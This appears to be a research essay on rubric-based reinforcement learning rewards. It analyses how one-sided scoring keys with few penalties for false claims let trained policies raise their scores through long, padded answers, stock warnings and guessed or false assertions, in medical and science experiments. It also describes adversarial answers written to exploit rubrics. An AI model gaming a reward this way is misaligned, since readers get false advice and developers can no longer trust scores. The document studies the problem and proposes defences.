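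- Start from an answer with a high score. The haemophilia answer in the example from Ravichandran and colleagues earned 7 points and lost 10, for a total of −3 out of 25. HealthBench raises negative scores to zero, so another mistake could not have lowered it.
- Insert a second false claim after the first. An item such as "contains no incorrect statements" can take its points away only once, so later errors may be free.
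- Choose the false claims without looking at the rubric.

The last precaution matters most. Suppose a developer adds two false-statement items to the Challenger key, worth −2 each, for the claims about the exploding engine and the heat shield. Penalty items now hold 4 of the 14 points of weight, or 29%, which looks adequate. Inserting either claim lowers the score because the key lists both, but inserting the claim that lightning struck the shuttle changes nothing because no item covers it. If the auditor picks the claims independently of the key, perhaps from the policy's own wrong answers, the fraction that lower the score estimates how much of the policy's false output the key penalizes.

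### When a guess pays

That fraction turns out to matter as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose a policy could add a claim to its answer and the claim is true with probability $p$. If it is true, it matches a rewarded item with probability $m$ and earns $w$ points. If it is false, it matches a listed error with probability $q$ and costs $c$ points. Leaving the claim out earns nothing and costs nothing. On average, then, asserting the claim changes the score by

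$$p\,m\,w - (1 - p)\,q\,c$$

This is positive, and asserting pays, when

$$p > \frac{q\,c}{m\,w + q\,c}$$

Dividing the score by the rubric's total weight scales $w$ and $c$ by the same factor, so it doesn't change the threshold. The formula assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, that the answer has not already earned credit for the item, and that no minimum score limits the penalty.

The claim on any one prompt is either true or false, so $p$ is how often the policy is right across many prompts on which it is equally confident. The formula shows whether asserting claims at that level of confidence gains or loses points overall. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, which can shift the exact threshold but doesn't change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

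If true claims always match a rewarded item ($m = 1$), the thresholds are:

| Penalty for a listed error | Chance that a false claim is listed ($q$) | Asserting pays when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| none | any | 0 |
| same as the reward ($c = w$) | 1 | 0.5 |
| same as the reward ($c = w$) | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| 20 times the reward ($c = 20w$) | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty for false claims, any claim that might be true raises the expected score, even one with a 1% chance. If the penalty equals the reward and the key covers every false claim, only claims that are more likely true than false raise the expected score. If the key covers only one false claim in twenty, the same penalty deters very little, and a claim with a 10% chance of being true still raises the expected score.

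A penalty twenty times as large would make up for this on average, returning the threshold to 0.5, but a penalty of any size deters only the errors that the key can recognize. The exploding engine is on the list, so $q$ is 1 and the threshold is now about 0.95, which gives the policy reason to be extremely cautious about claiming it. The lightning strike is not listed, so $q$ and the threshold are both 0, and the policy has no reason to be careful about it.

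The value of $m$ also varies from claim to claim. The policy has no access to the rubric, but training can reinforce the kinds of claim that tend to match it. For an incidental detail that only one rubric in ten would include, $m$ is 0.1, and a penalty with $c = w$ and $q = 0.05$ gives a threshold of 0.33. For the cause of an accident, which nearly every rubric would include, the same penalty gives a threshold near 0.05. A weak penalty therefore discourages guessing about details more than guessing about the main point, where a wrong answer usually does more harm.

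An item that requires a specific dose without giving the right one is even worse, because a false claim earns $w$ just as a true one does. Guessing therefore raises the score, no matter how unlikely the guess is to be correct.

### Negative marking in exams

Exam boards have long faced the same problem with students who guess. They usually use negative marking, which deducts marks for a wrong answer but not for a blank. With one mark for a correct answer and $q = m = 1$, the threshold becomes $c/(1 + c)$. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a mark gives a threshold of 0.2. This equals the chance that a blind guess is right, so random guessing neither gains nor loses marks on average.

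In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list several exams that use or have used penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. They propose the same for tests of language models. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1 - t)$ marks, which is 1 mark for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 marks for 0.9. They would also state the threshold in the question.

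The main argument of Kalai and colleagues concerns tests with no penalty for wrong answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. On such a test, admitting ignorance is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses, and the guesser gets the higher score. They argue that developers who optimize models for such tests help hallucination (plausible but false output) persist.

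"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten well-known benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point rubric, but the paper suggests that even there "I don't know" might score below an answer of fair quality that contains some invention.

This argument about incentives doesn't predict how strongly a given model will respond to them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from training. It added a reward for saying "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Changing the size of that reward shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate values cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger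 models. Giving half a mark for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as giving nothing for "I don't know" and deducting one mark for a wrong answer. In both cases, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 0.5.

A one-sided rubric amounts to right-or-wrong grading of each claim in an answer, with silence in place of "I don't know". Negative marking is harder to apply to a rubric than to an exam, because a rubric can penalize only the errors its items cover. An examiner who knows the correct option can recognize every wrong one, so $q$ is 1 for an exam.

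A policy can also make several guesses in one answer, while a student normally has to choose one. Suppose it asserts four causes for the loss of Challenger, one of which is correct. Under a one-sided key, it is certain to earn $w$. If the key covered every false cause and deducted $w$ for each, the answer would lose $2w$ overall. If the key covered only one false cause in twenty, the answer would still earn $0.85w$ on average.

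## What policies learn from keys made mostly of true statements

A one-sided key rewards a policy for asserting anything that might match an item. Only training experiments can show whether policies learn to do this, and the fullest evidence so far is in the second half of the paper by Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained a policy on RubricHub rubrics, in which presence-based items carry about 90% of the weight. After training, its answers met more of the items but contained more false claims, and judges that had not seen the rubric found them worse than its answers from before training.

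It is harder to say how much of this comes from the imbalance in the key. The team calls its evidence correlational, and several other explanations fit at least part of that evidence.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The team trained it with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they ran the training once with a cheap, error-prone judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a more accurate one (GPT-OSS-120B).

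Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric on 432 of 500 prompts. The trained policy's answer won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of those, and the reverse happened on eight.

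The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, a 7 means no detectable errors, a 5 means one or two, and a 3 means three or four. The average answer therefore fell from the level for one or two errors partway to the level for three or four. All three judges lowered their factual ratings, by 0.55 to 1.11 points.

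However, the judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of quality, but it probably increased the margin of 78.4%. No human readers compared the answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine with other policies (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B), other judges and three training runs per set-up. For Qwen3-4B, the score on HealthBench's case-specific items rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but the paper's "appropriateness" score, based on a separate set of items that doctors had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These items check whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. One trained policy, given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the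 doctors' items for that case. This is evidence of worse advice, though it doesn't show that the answers contained more false claims.

The reversal did not occur in every subject. In creative and practical writing, the two rubric-free judges in that study almost always preferred the trained policy, even though the writing rubrics had only positive weights. In science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained policy and the other nearly always preferred the untrained model. A lopsided key presumably does the least harm where there are few facts to get wrong.

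### Which items the policy learned to meet

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the share of presence-based items the medical policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Satisfaction rose most on items that require a warning or a referral to a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet many of these with a stock sentence. Satisfaction rose by 23.4 points on items that require mentioning a topic, and by only 12.5 points on items that require a specific assertion, which take actual knowledge to meet.

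Among the absence-based items, satisfaction of constraints, such as not inventing eligibility criteria, fell by 6.3 points. Satisfaction of items that check for errors rose by 2.9 points, even though the rubric-free judges found the answers less accurate. This may be because an answer that fails such an item for one error loses no more points for a second. Many answers were already failing these items before training, when satisfaction was only 36.2%.

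### More claims, at about the same error rate

The trained policy wrote much longer answers, with the average length on the medical prompts growing from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In the policy's answers to 200 prompts at eight stages of training, the total number of factual claims and the number of incorrect ones both increased.

They then compared each prompt with itself at different stages. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading, because answers to hard questions both meet fewer items and contain more errors. The correlations were:

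| Satisfaction of | with total claims | with incorrect claims | with share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based items | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based items | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

As the policy satisfied more presence-based items, it made more claims and a greater number of false ones, but the proportion of false claims did not change correspondingly. Suppose an answer grows from 20 claims to 50 and one claim in ten is false throughout. The reader now gets five false claims instead of two, although the policy is just as accurate per claim. The score on the factual correctness scale would fall because the scale counts errors.

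The correlations suggest that the policy mostly learned to make more claims, without each claim becoming more likely to be false. This differs a little from what the incentive alone would predict. If false claims aren't penalized, a policy gains reward by adding claims that are less and less likely to be true, so its error rate should rise. The correlations show no sign of that. Three extra false claims about a drug are still harmful to a reader who acts on the answer, even if the error rate hasn't risen.

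Comparing each prompt with itself removes differences in difficulty from the correlations, but not changes over the course of training. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

Ryu and colleagues give an example of how added text can introduce an error. They asked a policy trained on a coverage reward to calculate the work done by a force as a particle moves around a circle. It got the correct answer, 2π, then added a verification step that wrongly described the force as conservative. A conservative force would do zero work around the circle. After an attempt to explain away the contradiction, the policy gave 2π again. A rubric that checks only for the right method and result would give this answer full marks.

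### A model with the facts in front of it

A policy with seven billion parameters contains little medical knowledge, so it may make false statements whenever training rewards it for saying more. *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this explanation, because its policy was larger and had the relevant facts in the prompt.

The team collected 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and technical standards, and changed the names and numbers in them so that a model could not answer from memory. Language models then wrote questions about the altered documents and a rubric for each question. Each rubric had at least seven items, at least five of which had to cite specific values from the document. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers. The team then trained it with reinforcement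 learning, using the share of rubric items passed as the reward.

CL-bench tests learning from long documents, and an answer counts only if it passes every item. During the reinforcement learning stage, accuracy on CL-bench rose from 22.8% to 24.6%, and the typical answer grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens. The policy also failed items about avoiding hallucination roughly 2% more often. The paper suggests that the policy was writing more to satisfy the rubric, "at the cost of hallucination".

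This is weak evidence, since 2% is a small change and the paper gives no margin of error. But it shows the same pattern in a setting where the policy could have checked every claim against the document.

The team then penalized the length of the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer. The penalty started at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward by 16,000. The typical reasoning shrank from 10,481 to 4,012 tokens and the typical answer from 2,569 to 1,754, but accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.91%, below its level before reinforcement learning. The paper does not report whether the shorter answers contained fewer hallucinations. The penalty was also a poor test of whether padding causes hallucinations, because it mainly limited the reasoning.

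### Other explanations

If the training judge awards points for items that an answer doesn't meet, the policy can learn to exploit these errors. This explains part of the loss of quality in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker training judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. From these figures, someone could reasonably expect a perfect judge to eliminate the remaining loss.

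The main evidence against this is that the frontier judges, when given the rubric, also preferred the trained policy by a wide margin. The policy met more rubric items, but its answers still got worse on qualities that the rubric hardly covered. The stronger training judge did make mistakes, but nobody has measured how much of the remaining decline those mistakes caused.

In the medical run, satisfaction of presence-based items had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length, while satisfaction of absence-based items had essentially none. This is evidence against a general bias toward long answers in language-model judges, which would make any rubric teach a policy to write more. A judge with that bias should pass long answers on every kind of item.

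A one-sided key probably does harm by making answers longer, since it does not penalize extra text. However, shortening the answers does not necessarily undo the harm. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum answer length in training, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. That experiment did not count false claims, so they may have fallen as the answers got shorter.

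**Small policies with little knowledge.** A policy that knew everything could satisfy a one-sided key with only true statements. Limited knowledge must therefore be part of any explanation for the false ones, and larger models may make fewer of them under the same key. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only to study judge error. They did not report whether the larger models' answers became less factual.

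But ignorance doesn't explain why training would make the problem worse. The same seven-billion-parameter model made fewer false claims before training, when its answers were shorter. The results of *Learning to Learn from Context* also suggest that supplying the facts doesn't entirely remove the problem.

**The training data.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether RubricHub's prompts or example answers were themselves harmful by training a model to imitate the example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, from 54.1 for the untrained model. Imitating answers that the rubric rated highly therefore did no harm, but training a policy to raise its own rubric score did. Holding the policy closer to its starting point prevented the damage only when the restriction was strong enough to stop it learning much.

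The most serious rival explanation is the way points are added up, because it suggests a different remedy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss in appropriateness to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the main point by satisfying easy items. Its experiment kept the wording of every item and changed only the scoring, so that the items formed a few groups and a group earned points only if the answer met all of its items. Appropriateness then ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovered about a third of the loss.

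The items in both runs were equally one-sided, so the imbalance cannot be the only cause of bad advice. But two-thirds of the loss remained. Appropriateness also differs from accuracy. A policy could meet every item in a group and still add, without penalty, a false sentence about something the group did not cover.

The closest existing test suggests, but does not establish, that a key without a penalty for false claims lowers factual correctness. With the same untrained model and medical data, Ryu and colleagues found that factual correctness fell from 4.90 to 3.77 under the ordinary reward, but only to 4.81 when the reward also measured how much of the answer was correct and needed. The new reward discouraged unnecessary text as well as false claims, so either change could explain the smaller drop.

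### What the HealthBench comparison adds

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis of the medical policy on HealthBench, where absence-based items hold 22.5% of the weight instead of 8.6%. The same changes appeared, but most were smaller:

| Change after training | RubricHub prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
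| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Presence-based items met | +14.9 points | +8.7 points |
| Absence-based items met | −2.0 points | −0.3 points |
| Answer length | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |

The paper describes the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. Treating them as a dose-response result, in which a less one-sided key produces fewer false claims, would go further than the paper does.

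The design doesn't support that reading. The team gave HealthBench's questions to the policy they had trained on RubricHub, without training a second one on HealthBench's rubrics, so both columns describe what that policy learned from the same one-sided key. The judges that rated factual correctness, conciseness and overall quality saw no rubric. HealthBench's key therefore could not have affected the policy's answers or those ratings.

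The difference more likely comes from the questions. HealthBench consists of conversations, many with several turns, so a habit learned on RubricHub's prompts may only partly carry over. The smaller growth in length fits this explanation.

The balance of the HealthBench key can help explain a different result. Among prompts where both sets of verdicts produced a majority winner, rubric-based judges chose the trained policy's answer 68% of the time on HealthBench and 86% on RubricHub. A key with more weight on faults gives less credit for additional content. But this concerns how a key scores finished answers, and we can infer little from it about what a policy would learn.

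The comparison is still evidence that the habit spreads. A policy trained on rubrics written by language models also wrote longer and less accurate answers to new questions, but still scored higher on rubrics written by doctors.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A direct test would train copies of the same policy on keys that differ only in how much they penalize false claims. The prompts, the judge and the method of adding up points would stay the same. At least four versions are necessary:

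| Version | Reward | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the one-sided key | none, as this is the baseline |
| Penalties | the same key, plus items against false claims with 30% of the weight | the imbalance causes false claims |
| More true statements | the same key, plus true-statement items with 30% of the weight | any longer rubric, or less weight on the old items, has the same effect |
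| Length-matched | the original key, with a length penalty that makes answers as short as those in the penalties version | shorter answers account for the whole improvement |

Evaluators who had not seen any of the keys would count the true and false claims in each answer. They would need both counts, because a policy can eliminate false claims by saying almost nothing. Subject experts should check at least a sample, since every comparison of finished answers described above relied on language models.

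If the version with penalties made fewer false claims than both the length-matched version and the one with more true statements, the imbalance itself would be a cause of false claims. If it only matched the length-matched version, the unbalanced key would be causing false claims by encouraging long answers, and a limit on length might work as well as a balanced key. Repeating the test with penalties at 10% and 50% of the weight would show whether more balance leads to fewer false claims.

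A null result would be informative only if the penalties covered the errors the policy made. The developer should measure that coverage before training, using false claims the items' author has not seen, taken from the policy's own answers. If coverage is very low, the version with penalties would barely differ from the original, and the experiment could not show whether balance matters.

The experiment would need a moderate amount of computing by the standards of this research. Each of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues took about a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, so four versions with three training runs each would take about 18 days on the same equipment. Repeating each run matters because the team could train each set-up only once, so it is unclear how much of any difference is due to chance.

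## Writing items that catch false assertions

A penalty deters only the errors that its items cover, so a rubric's author has to work out which false claims the policy is likely to make. For the Challenger question, the author can choose from at least five kinds of item:

| Kind of item | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named false statement | "States that a main engine exploded" | that claim in any wording | every other false claim |
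| Contradiction of a rewarded fact | "States that the morning of the launch was warm" | wrong answers on points the key already covers | errors about anything else |
| Confusion with a similar case | "States that heat-shield damage caused the loss of Challenger" | facts about Columbia given as facts about Challenger | errors that don't come from another case |
| Invented source or figure | "Cites an official report on the accident that is not on this list" | made-up authorities | real reports with made-up contents |
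| General instruction | "Contains a factual error" | in principle, any error | errors the judge doesn't recognize, and every error after the first |

The kinds overlap, since the heat-shield item also names a false statement. They differ mainly in where the author looks for errors.

An item that names a specific false statement is the easiest to judge, because the judge only has to decide whether the answer makes that statement. But if the item names one false cause and the answer wrongly blames another, such as lightning, the answer loses no points.

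An item that penalizes any contradiction of a fact can catch more false assertions than one that names a particular error. "States that the shuttle broke up at a time other than about 73 seconds after launch" catches every wrong time. Causes need more care, because an item against "any cause other than the O-ring" would penalize an answer for correctly mentioning the cold or the decision to launch. The Rogers Commission found that no part of the shuttle system other than the booster joint had contributed, so the author can safely write "Names a part of the shuttle other than the booster joint as the original cause". That item catches answers that blame the engine, the heat shield or a faulty computer, but not those that blame something outside the shuttle, such as lightning.

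*MetaRubric* (2026) requires each wrong option in a multiple-choice question to be "false for this source but plausible in another case", which is also a useful rule for items that catch confusions. Heat-shield damage as the cause of the Challenger accident passes this test because it destroyed Columbia in 2003. The item must name Challenger, or it will penalize an answer that correctly contrasts the two accidents.

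Invented sources are harder to catch because a judge can't easily tell that a report doesn't exist. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instruct their rubric writer to make every item checkable without outside knowledge. For example, the rubric writer should replace "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner" with a list of acceptable names. A key can list the official reports on Challenger, but the list has to be complete. A committee of the House of Representatives also investigated the accident, so a list containing only the Rogers Commission's report would penalize a true citation. No rubric author could list every genuine paper on a common disease. Invented figures are also hard to catch when the key has no true figure to compare them with.

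With a general instruction, the rubric writer doesn't have to predict errors, but the judge has to find them. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on four generic items, including one against factual errors and hallucinations, and it did worse than policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Since the generic items replaced the specific ones, this doesn't show whether adding a general item to specific ones helps. Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed list of requirements to human-written rubrics. The policy's score on the human-written items fell from 61.0 to 59.4 for general questions and rose from 39.2 to 39.7 for expert ones. However, the list covered more than truthfulness. A later section describes more direct tests.

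Experts who know a subject's usual mistakes can write very specific penalties. One rubric in Rezaei and colleagues' data is for a question about making a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a small molecule with two carbon atoms. An answer loses 5 points if it "claims aldol condensation for glyoxal", a reaction that glyoxal can't undergo by itself; 8 if it forms a six-membered ring from too few carbon atoms; and 10 if it proposes an impossible structure. Five such items account for 33 of the rubric's 86 points of weight, or 38%. In RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, items aimed at false claims account for at most 8.6% of the weight.

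### Training with and without pitfalls

Gunjal and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test of negative items so far, and found no effect. OpenAI's o3-mini, with reference answers to work from, wrote rubrics for about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full rubrics and on versions with one element removed. They then scored each trained policy on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' rubrics:

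| Training rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All items | 37.2% |
| No pitfall items | 37.2% |
| No category labels, such as "essential" | 38.8% |
| Essential items only | 34.9% |

They suggest this is because good pitfalls are hard to generate automatically. The writer has to anticipate the model's most common or most serious failures, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Pitfalls written without them may be too vague or describe errors the model doesn't make.

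The team measured an overall rubric score, not factual accuracy, so the pitfalls may still have reduced false claims. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench is on things an answer should contain, so a policy that made fewer false claims but also left more out could have gotten the same score.

The pitfalls may also have poorly represented penalties for false claims, because the team's instructions for medical rubrics allow pitfalls that penalize omissions. If the rubrics in this test followed those instructions, removing the pitfalls probably also removed some penalties for omissions.

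Small effects would also have been hard to detect. The comparison has no margins of error, and the paper elsewhere gives 35.9% for what appears to be a very similar set-up, a policy trained on o3-mini rubrics with reference answers. A difference of one or two points may therefore mean little.

### When an item affects training

Gunjal and colleagues' explanation has a more exact form under GRPO. An item changes no advantages when every rollout gets the same verdict on it, so a penalty for an error that the policy never makes has no effect.

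Suppose a penalty item has weight $w$, which is negative, and a share $v$ of the rollouts in a group make the error. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the item contributes $w(1-v)$ to each rollout that makes the error and $-wv$ to each one that doesn't. The average square of these contributions, which is the item's variance within the group, is

$$w^2\,v(1-v)$$

This is zero when $v$ is 0 or 1 and greatest when half the rollouts make the error. If one of 16 rollouts makes the error, $v(1-v)$ is about 0.06, compared with 0.25 if eight do.

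Chance also determines whether a rare error turns up at all. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that $G$ pass-or-fail results all agree as $v^G + (1-v)^G$, where $v$ is now the long-run rate. For a single item and 16 rollouts, this gives:

| How often the policy makes the error | Chance that all 16 rollouts agree |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | almost none |
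| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

If an error occurs in one answer in a hundred, a rubric item that penalizes it has no effect 85% of the times the policy trains on that prompt.

An item with low variance has less influence than the others, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole update smaller. As *SCOPE* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to the number of rollouts, whatever the original spread, provided there is some. Suppose half the rollouts meet each of the five true-statement items in the Challenger key, and the items vary independently. A 2-point penalty for the exploding engine would account for 17% of the variance in reward if half the rollouts made the claim, but only about 4% if one in sixteen did, though that one rollout would still lose the full two points.

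An error that every rollout makes is a worse problem. No penalty can correct it, however large, because the policy has to produce an answer without the error before GRPO can favour it. *CriPO* (2026) describes the same limit for wanted behaviour that no rollout shows, and also trains the policy to match the predictions it makes when given privileged information. The paper identifies a related problem with adding all the items into one score. A rollout that avoids the engine claim but misses several true statements can still get a negative advantage, so training discourages its correct sentences along with the rest.

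Many items have no effect for these reasons. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled rollouts from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and a collection of questions about images. Between 17% and 26% of the items were met by every rollout, and another 20–33% were met by none. Together these items held 45–51% of the weight within their categories. The human-assigned weights were almost unrelated to how much the rollouts differed on each item, so raising the weight of an important item would often have changed nothing.

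Their remedy is to adjust the weights during training. After each pass through the data, they calculate the standard deviation of the verdicts on every item and compare it with the average for the item's category. Items on which rollouts differ more than average get a higher multiplier, and the rest get a lower one. The multiplier changes gradually and stays between 0.67 and 1.5. The total weight of each category remains fixed, so an item about style can't take weight from items about truthfulness.

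This method scored highest in 24 of 30 comparisons across several policies and benchmarks. On HealthBench, one policy reached 32.7%, compared with 29.6% under fixed weights and 28.0% before training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* later improved on this method by an average of 0.8 points, using a model from educational testing that estimates how hard each item is and how well it separates strong answers from weak ones. Its policies also wrote shorter answers, with typical lengths 11–48% below those from ordinary GRPO.

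Neither result shows what happens to penalties for false claims. Tyagi and colleagues define their method for positive weights and did not test penalty items separately. If the method were applied to penalties, an item's multiplier would fall once the policy stopped making that error, because its rollouts would no longer differ on the item. If the error then returned, the penalty would be weaker than before. The lower limit of 0.67 reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

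### Items drawn from the policy's answers

The obvious way to write items on which rollouts differ is to read the rollouts. Chen and colleagues call rubrics distilled from past failures "error-inductive." Two teams have automated something similar during training, though neither tested penalties for false claims in isolation.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model read search results for each question and wrote a permanent set of items. At every training step, GPT-4.1 then read all the rollouts for a question, including the pages they had retrieved, and wrote new positive items about their strengths and negative items about their common faults. A second model scored the rollouts. The system deleted any new item on which all rollouts scored the same,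 and kept those of the rest whose scores had the highest standard deviations.

Without the evolving items, average performance on three benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the gap grew as training went on. That comparison removed the positive and negative items together, so the effect of the negative ones is unknown. The paper's example of a negative item is also about copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores, which isn't a false claim.

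The system's deletion rule also causes a problem for penalties. If a negative item works so well that no rollout shows the fault, the system deletes it, and nothing penalizes the fault until GPT-4.1 detects it again. Keeping a few successful penalties permanently would avoid this.

A separate comparison from the same project supports giving the item writer sources. The starting model scored 54.7. After 500 training steps, policies trained on items written from search results averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for items written from a model's memory and 54.8 for one general rubric. Shao and colleagues did not measure false claims separately here, but a writer who has the facts can more easily recognize an invented claim.

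Rezaei and colleagues compare the policy's answers with those of a control policy, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. They sample eight answers from each and pair them. For every pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, looks for signs of reward hacking, and writes new items from what it finds. After it merges duplicates, about eight items remain, which the team adds to the human-written rubric before scoring the policy's rollouts.

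On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, the policy's answers beat a reference model's 55.0% of the time, compared with 46.4% for a policy trained only on the human-written rubrics. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Comparing pairs seems to have mattered, since the figures were 48.1% and 33.6% when o3-mini wrote items from single answers.

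These gains don't show whether penalty items help, because the instructions to o3-mini require a positive weight for every new item. Some of the new items reward the absence of a fault, such as excessive detail, but the team did not test them separately. The human-written expert rubrics do contain penalties, like those in the glyoxal example, but both policies trained on them, so comparing the policies doesn't isolate the penalties' effect.

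The method may also miss many false claims. Under its instructions, o3-mini must list differences between two answers without introducing items from its own knowledge. If both answers say that a main engine exploded, there is no difference to list. If only one does, o3-mini has no source for checking which answer is right.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before training starts. One of their examples is a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their system repairs such rubrics in repeated rounds:

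1. An attacker, played by a language model, writes a complete answer that should meet every item but seriously fails the task, and describes its defect.
2. The judge checks whether the answer does get full marks.
3. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would detect the defect and similar ones.
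5. The system accepts the change if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid items remain intact.

It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

The team first tested how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. Repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original ones and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy dropped to 71.7%, and on two of the nine test sets it was lower than with the original rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalize valid answers.

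They then trained three policies on the rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. The team also reported scores on the accuracy items in a hard subset of HealthBench, which come closer to measuring false claims:

| Policy | Untrained | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.7 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
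| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 22.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8 | 32.3 | 35.0 |

Repair improved accuracy for two of the three policies, though a rival method did better with Qwen2.5-7B. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of items about false claims, because the repairs addressed any serious defect and every item had equal, positive weight. The average number of items also hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so much of the benefit may have come from rewriting existing items.

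The attacker, not the policy, wrote the flawed answers. An attacker can find a loophole before the policy does, but it may also spend rounds on errors the policy would never make. Rubric items that penalize those errors would have no effect under GRPO, so developers still need the policy's own answers to decide which defects matter.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that training goes wrong mainly when a reward can't distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones. A weak policy produces few excellent answers to learn from, so they refine rubrics by comparing pairs of answers from stronger models. In medicine, refining with four varied pairs of very good answers raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 0.30 to 0.35, while refining with one pair of weaker answers lowered it slightly. This approach suits items about what a better answer would contain.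 For penalties, the corresponding lesson is to look first for false claims in the policy's highest-scoring answers, because training reinforces those answers most.

### A drafting procedure

No one has tested the following procedure as a whole, but it combines the parts of these methods that suit penalties for false claims.

1. **Sample answers from the policy.** Use the same settings as in training, and take more than one group's worth. An error that occurs in 5% of answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, but only a 4% chance with 64.

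2. **Check the facts.** The checker should have reliable sources and should not see the rubric, because a list of expected errors may distract from the others. Start with the answers that the current rubric scores highest.

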